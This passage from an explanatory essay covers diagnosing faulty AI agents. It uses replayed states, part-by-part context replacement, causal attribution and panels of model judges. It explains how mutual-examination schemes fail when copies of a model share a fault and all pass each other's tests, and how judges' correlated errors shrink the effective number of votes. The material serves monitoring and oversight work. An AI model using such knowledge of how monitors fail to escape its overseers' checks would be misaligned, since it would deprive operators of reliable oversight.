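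This works only if the copy behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then restored each state five times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final results were the same throughout, so comparing only those would have missed the problem. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real agent.

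The operator therefore replays one of the missed reorders on an unedited copy several times, and the copy usually misses it too. Then the operator replaces one part of the context at a time:

| Part replaced in the copy | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| Instructions, with last month's version | 62 |
| Conversation, with correct text of the same length | 64 |
| Settings and saved program state, with fresh ones | 60 |
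| Stored memory, with last month's version | 89 |

Only replacing the memory restores the score. The operator then adds the suspect memory to a fresh session, and that session's score falls from 91 to 63. The operator finds the faulty note among the memory's 40 in six rounds, removing half of the remaining candidates each time. The agent had misread a delivery slip and written that all deliveries come in boxes of 12. It has multiplied every delivery by 12 since then, so it overestimates its stock and doesn't reorder.

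The replacement conversation has the same length because a shorter context can improve accuracy by itself. Its content can also strongly affect behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who replaced nearly all the earlier rounds of a repeated cooperation game with invented cooperative ones. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

A repair can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time from that point anyway, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for luck by measuring how much the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the component was the only cause. *DoVer* (Ma,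 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that several different edits could each repair the same failed task.

Correcting the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% when they started each fix from correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. The operator of the stock-keeping agent also has to place the missed orders and correct any stock records that the agent changed.

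### When another model is the examiner

An operator with many agents might ask them to examine each other. Engineers studied this arrangement long before language models, in computers whose parts could test one another. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which a journal published in 1967, assumed that a healthy unit always gives a correct verdict, while a faulty unit's verdict can be anything. They asked when the verdicts are enough to identify every faulty unit, if at most *t* are faulty. They proved that two conditions are necessary:

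- There must be at least 2*t* + 1 units.
- At least *t* other units must test each unit.

Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, later proved that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other.

With only 2*t* units, the verdicts can be symmetrical. Suppose four agents split into two pairs, and each agent passes its partner and fails both agents in the other pair. These verdicts would be the same whichever pair was faulty, so nobody could tell which one to repair. A fifth agent removes the ambiguity. If at most two of the five are faulty and every agent tests every other, the healthy agents form a group of at least three that all pass one another, and there are too few faulty agents to form a group that size.

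Copies of one model that share a fault break that assumption. Suppose each of five agents has a 5% chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, three or more will be faulty at once only about 0.1% of the time. But if a bad update damages weights that all five share, they all become faulty together, so a 5% chance of such an update is a 5% chance that the method fails. The copies may then all pass each other's tests. Preparata and colleagues note that when units test each other in a loop, unanimous passes mean that either none or all of them are faulty.

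Using different models avoids a shared fault in the weights, but it doesn't satisfy the assumption that healthy examiners are always right. Healthy language models make grading mistakes, and often the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

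A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of examiners and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli attributes only a small part of the panel's shortfall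 to shared difficulty.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so their three votes counted as about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so more independent evidence doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best single model (84.3% compared with 90.5%).

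These studies measured the ordinary mistakes of healthy models, so they don't show how well a panel would recognise a degraded agent. An operator can find out by giving the panel work from healthy agents and from agents with planted faults, then counting how often its members make the same mistake.

A single examiner whose verdicts the operator can trust is better still. In the 1966 model, a unit known to be healthy reveals the condition of every unit it tests, so no vote is needed. A simple program can play this role for the stock-keeping agent by comparing the agent's figures with a reliable warehouse database, but only for questions the database can answer.

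### Using self-reports to choose tests

Self-reports can still suggest what to test. Ma and colleagues use explanations of failures this way, although theirs come from a language model that reads the log, not from the agent. They treat each explanation as a hypothesis, edit the suspected message or plan, and rerun the job from that point. Depending on the tasks, this confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided. The explanations didn't need to be reliable, because the researchers used the reruns to decide which ones to accept.

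An operator can sometimes test an agent's written reasoning too. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that turns the reasoning into a small program, changes a number in the question and checks whether the program predicts the model's new answer. The method supported only 95 of the 579 incorrect traces it could test. But it can't test every question and, like other consistency checks, misses mistakes that the model repeats.

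In the stock example, finding the bad note took six rounds. The operator could first have asked the agent which notes it used to calculate its stock. If the agent had named the note about boxes of 12, removing that note and rerunning the tasks would have confirmed the fault in one round. If it had named a harmless note, the score would have stayed near 61, and the operator would have lost one round before going back to removing half the notes at a time.
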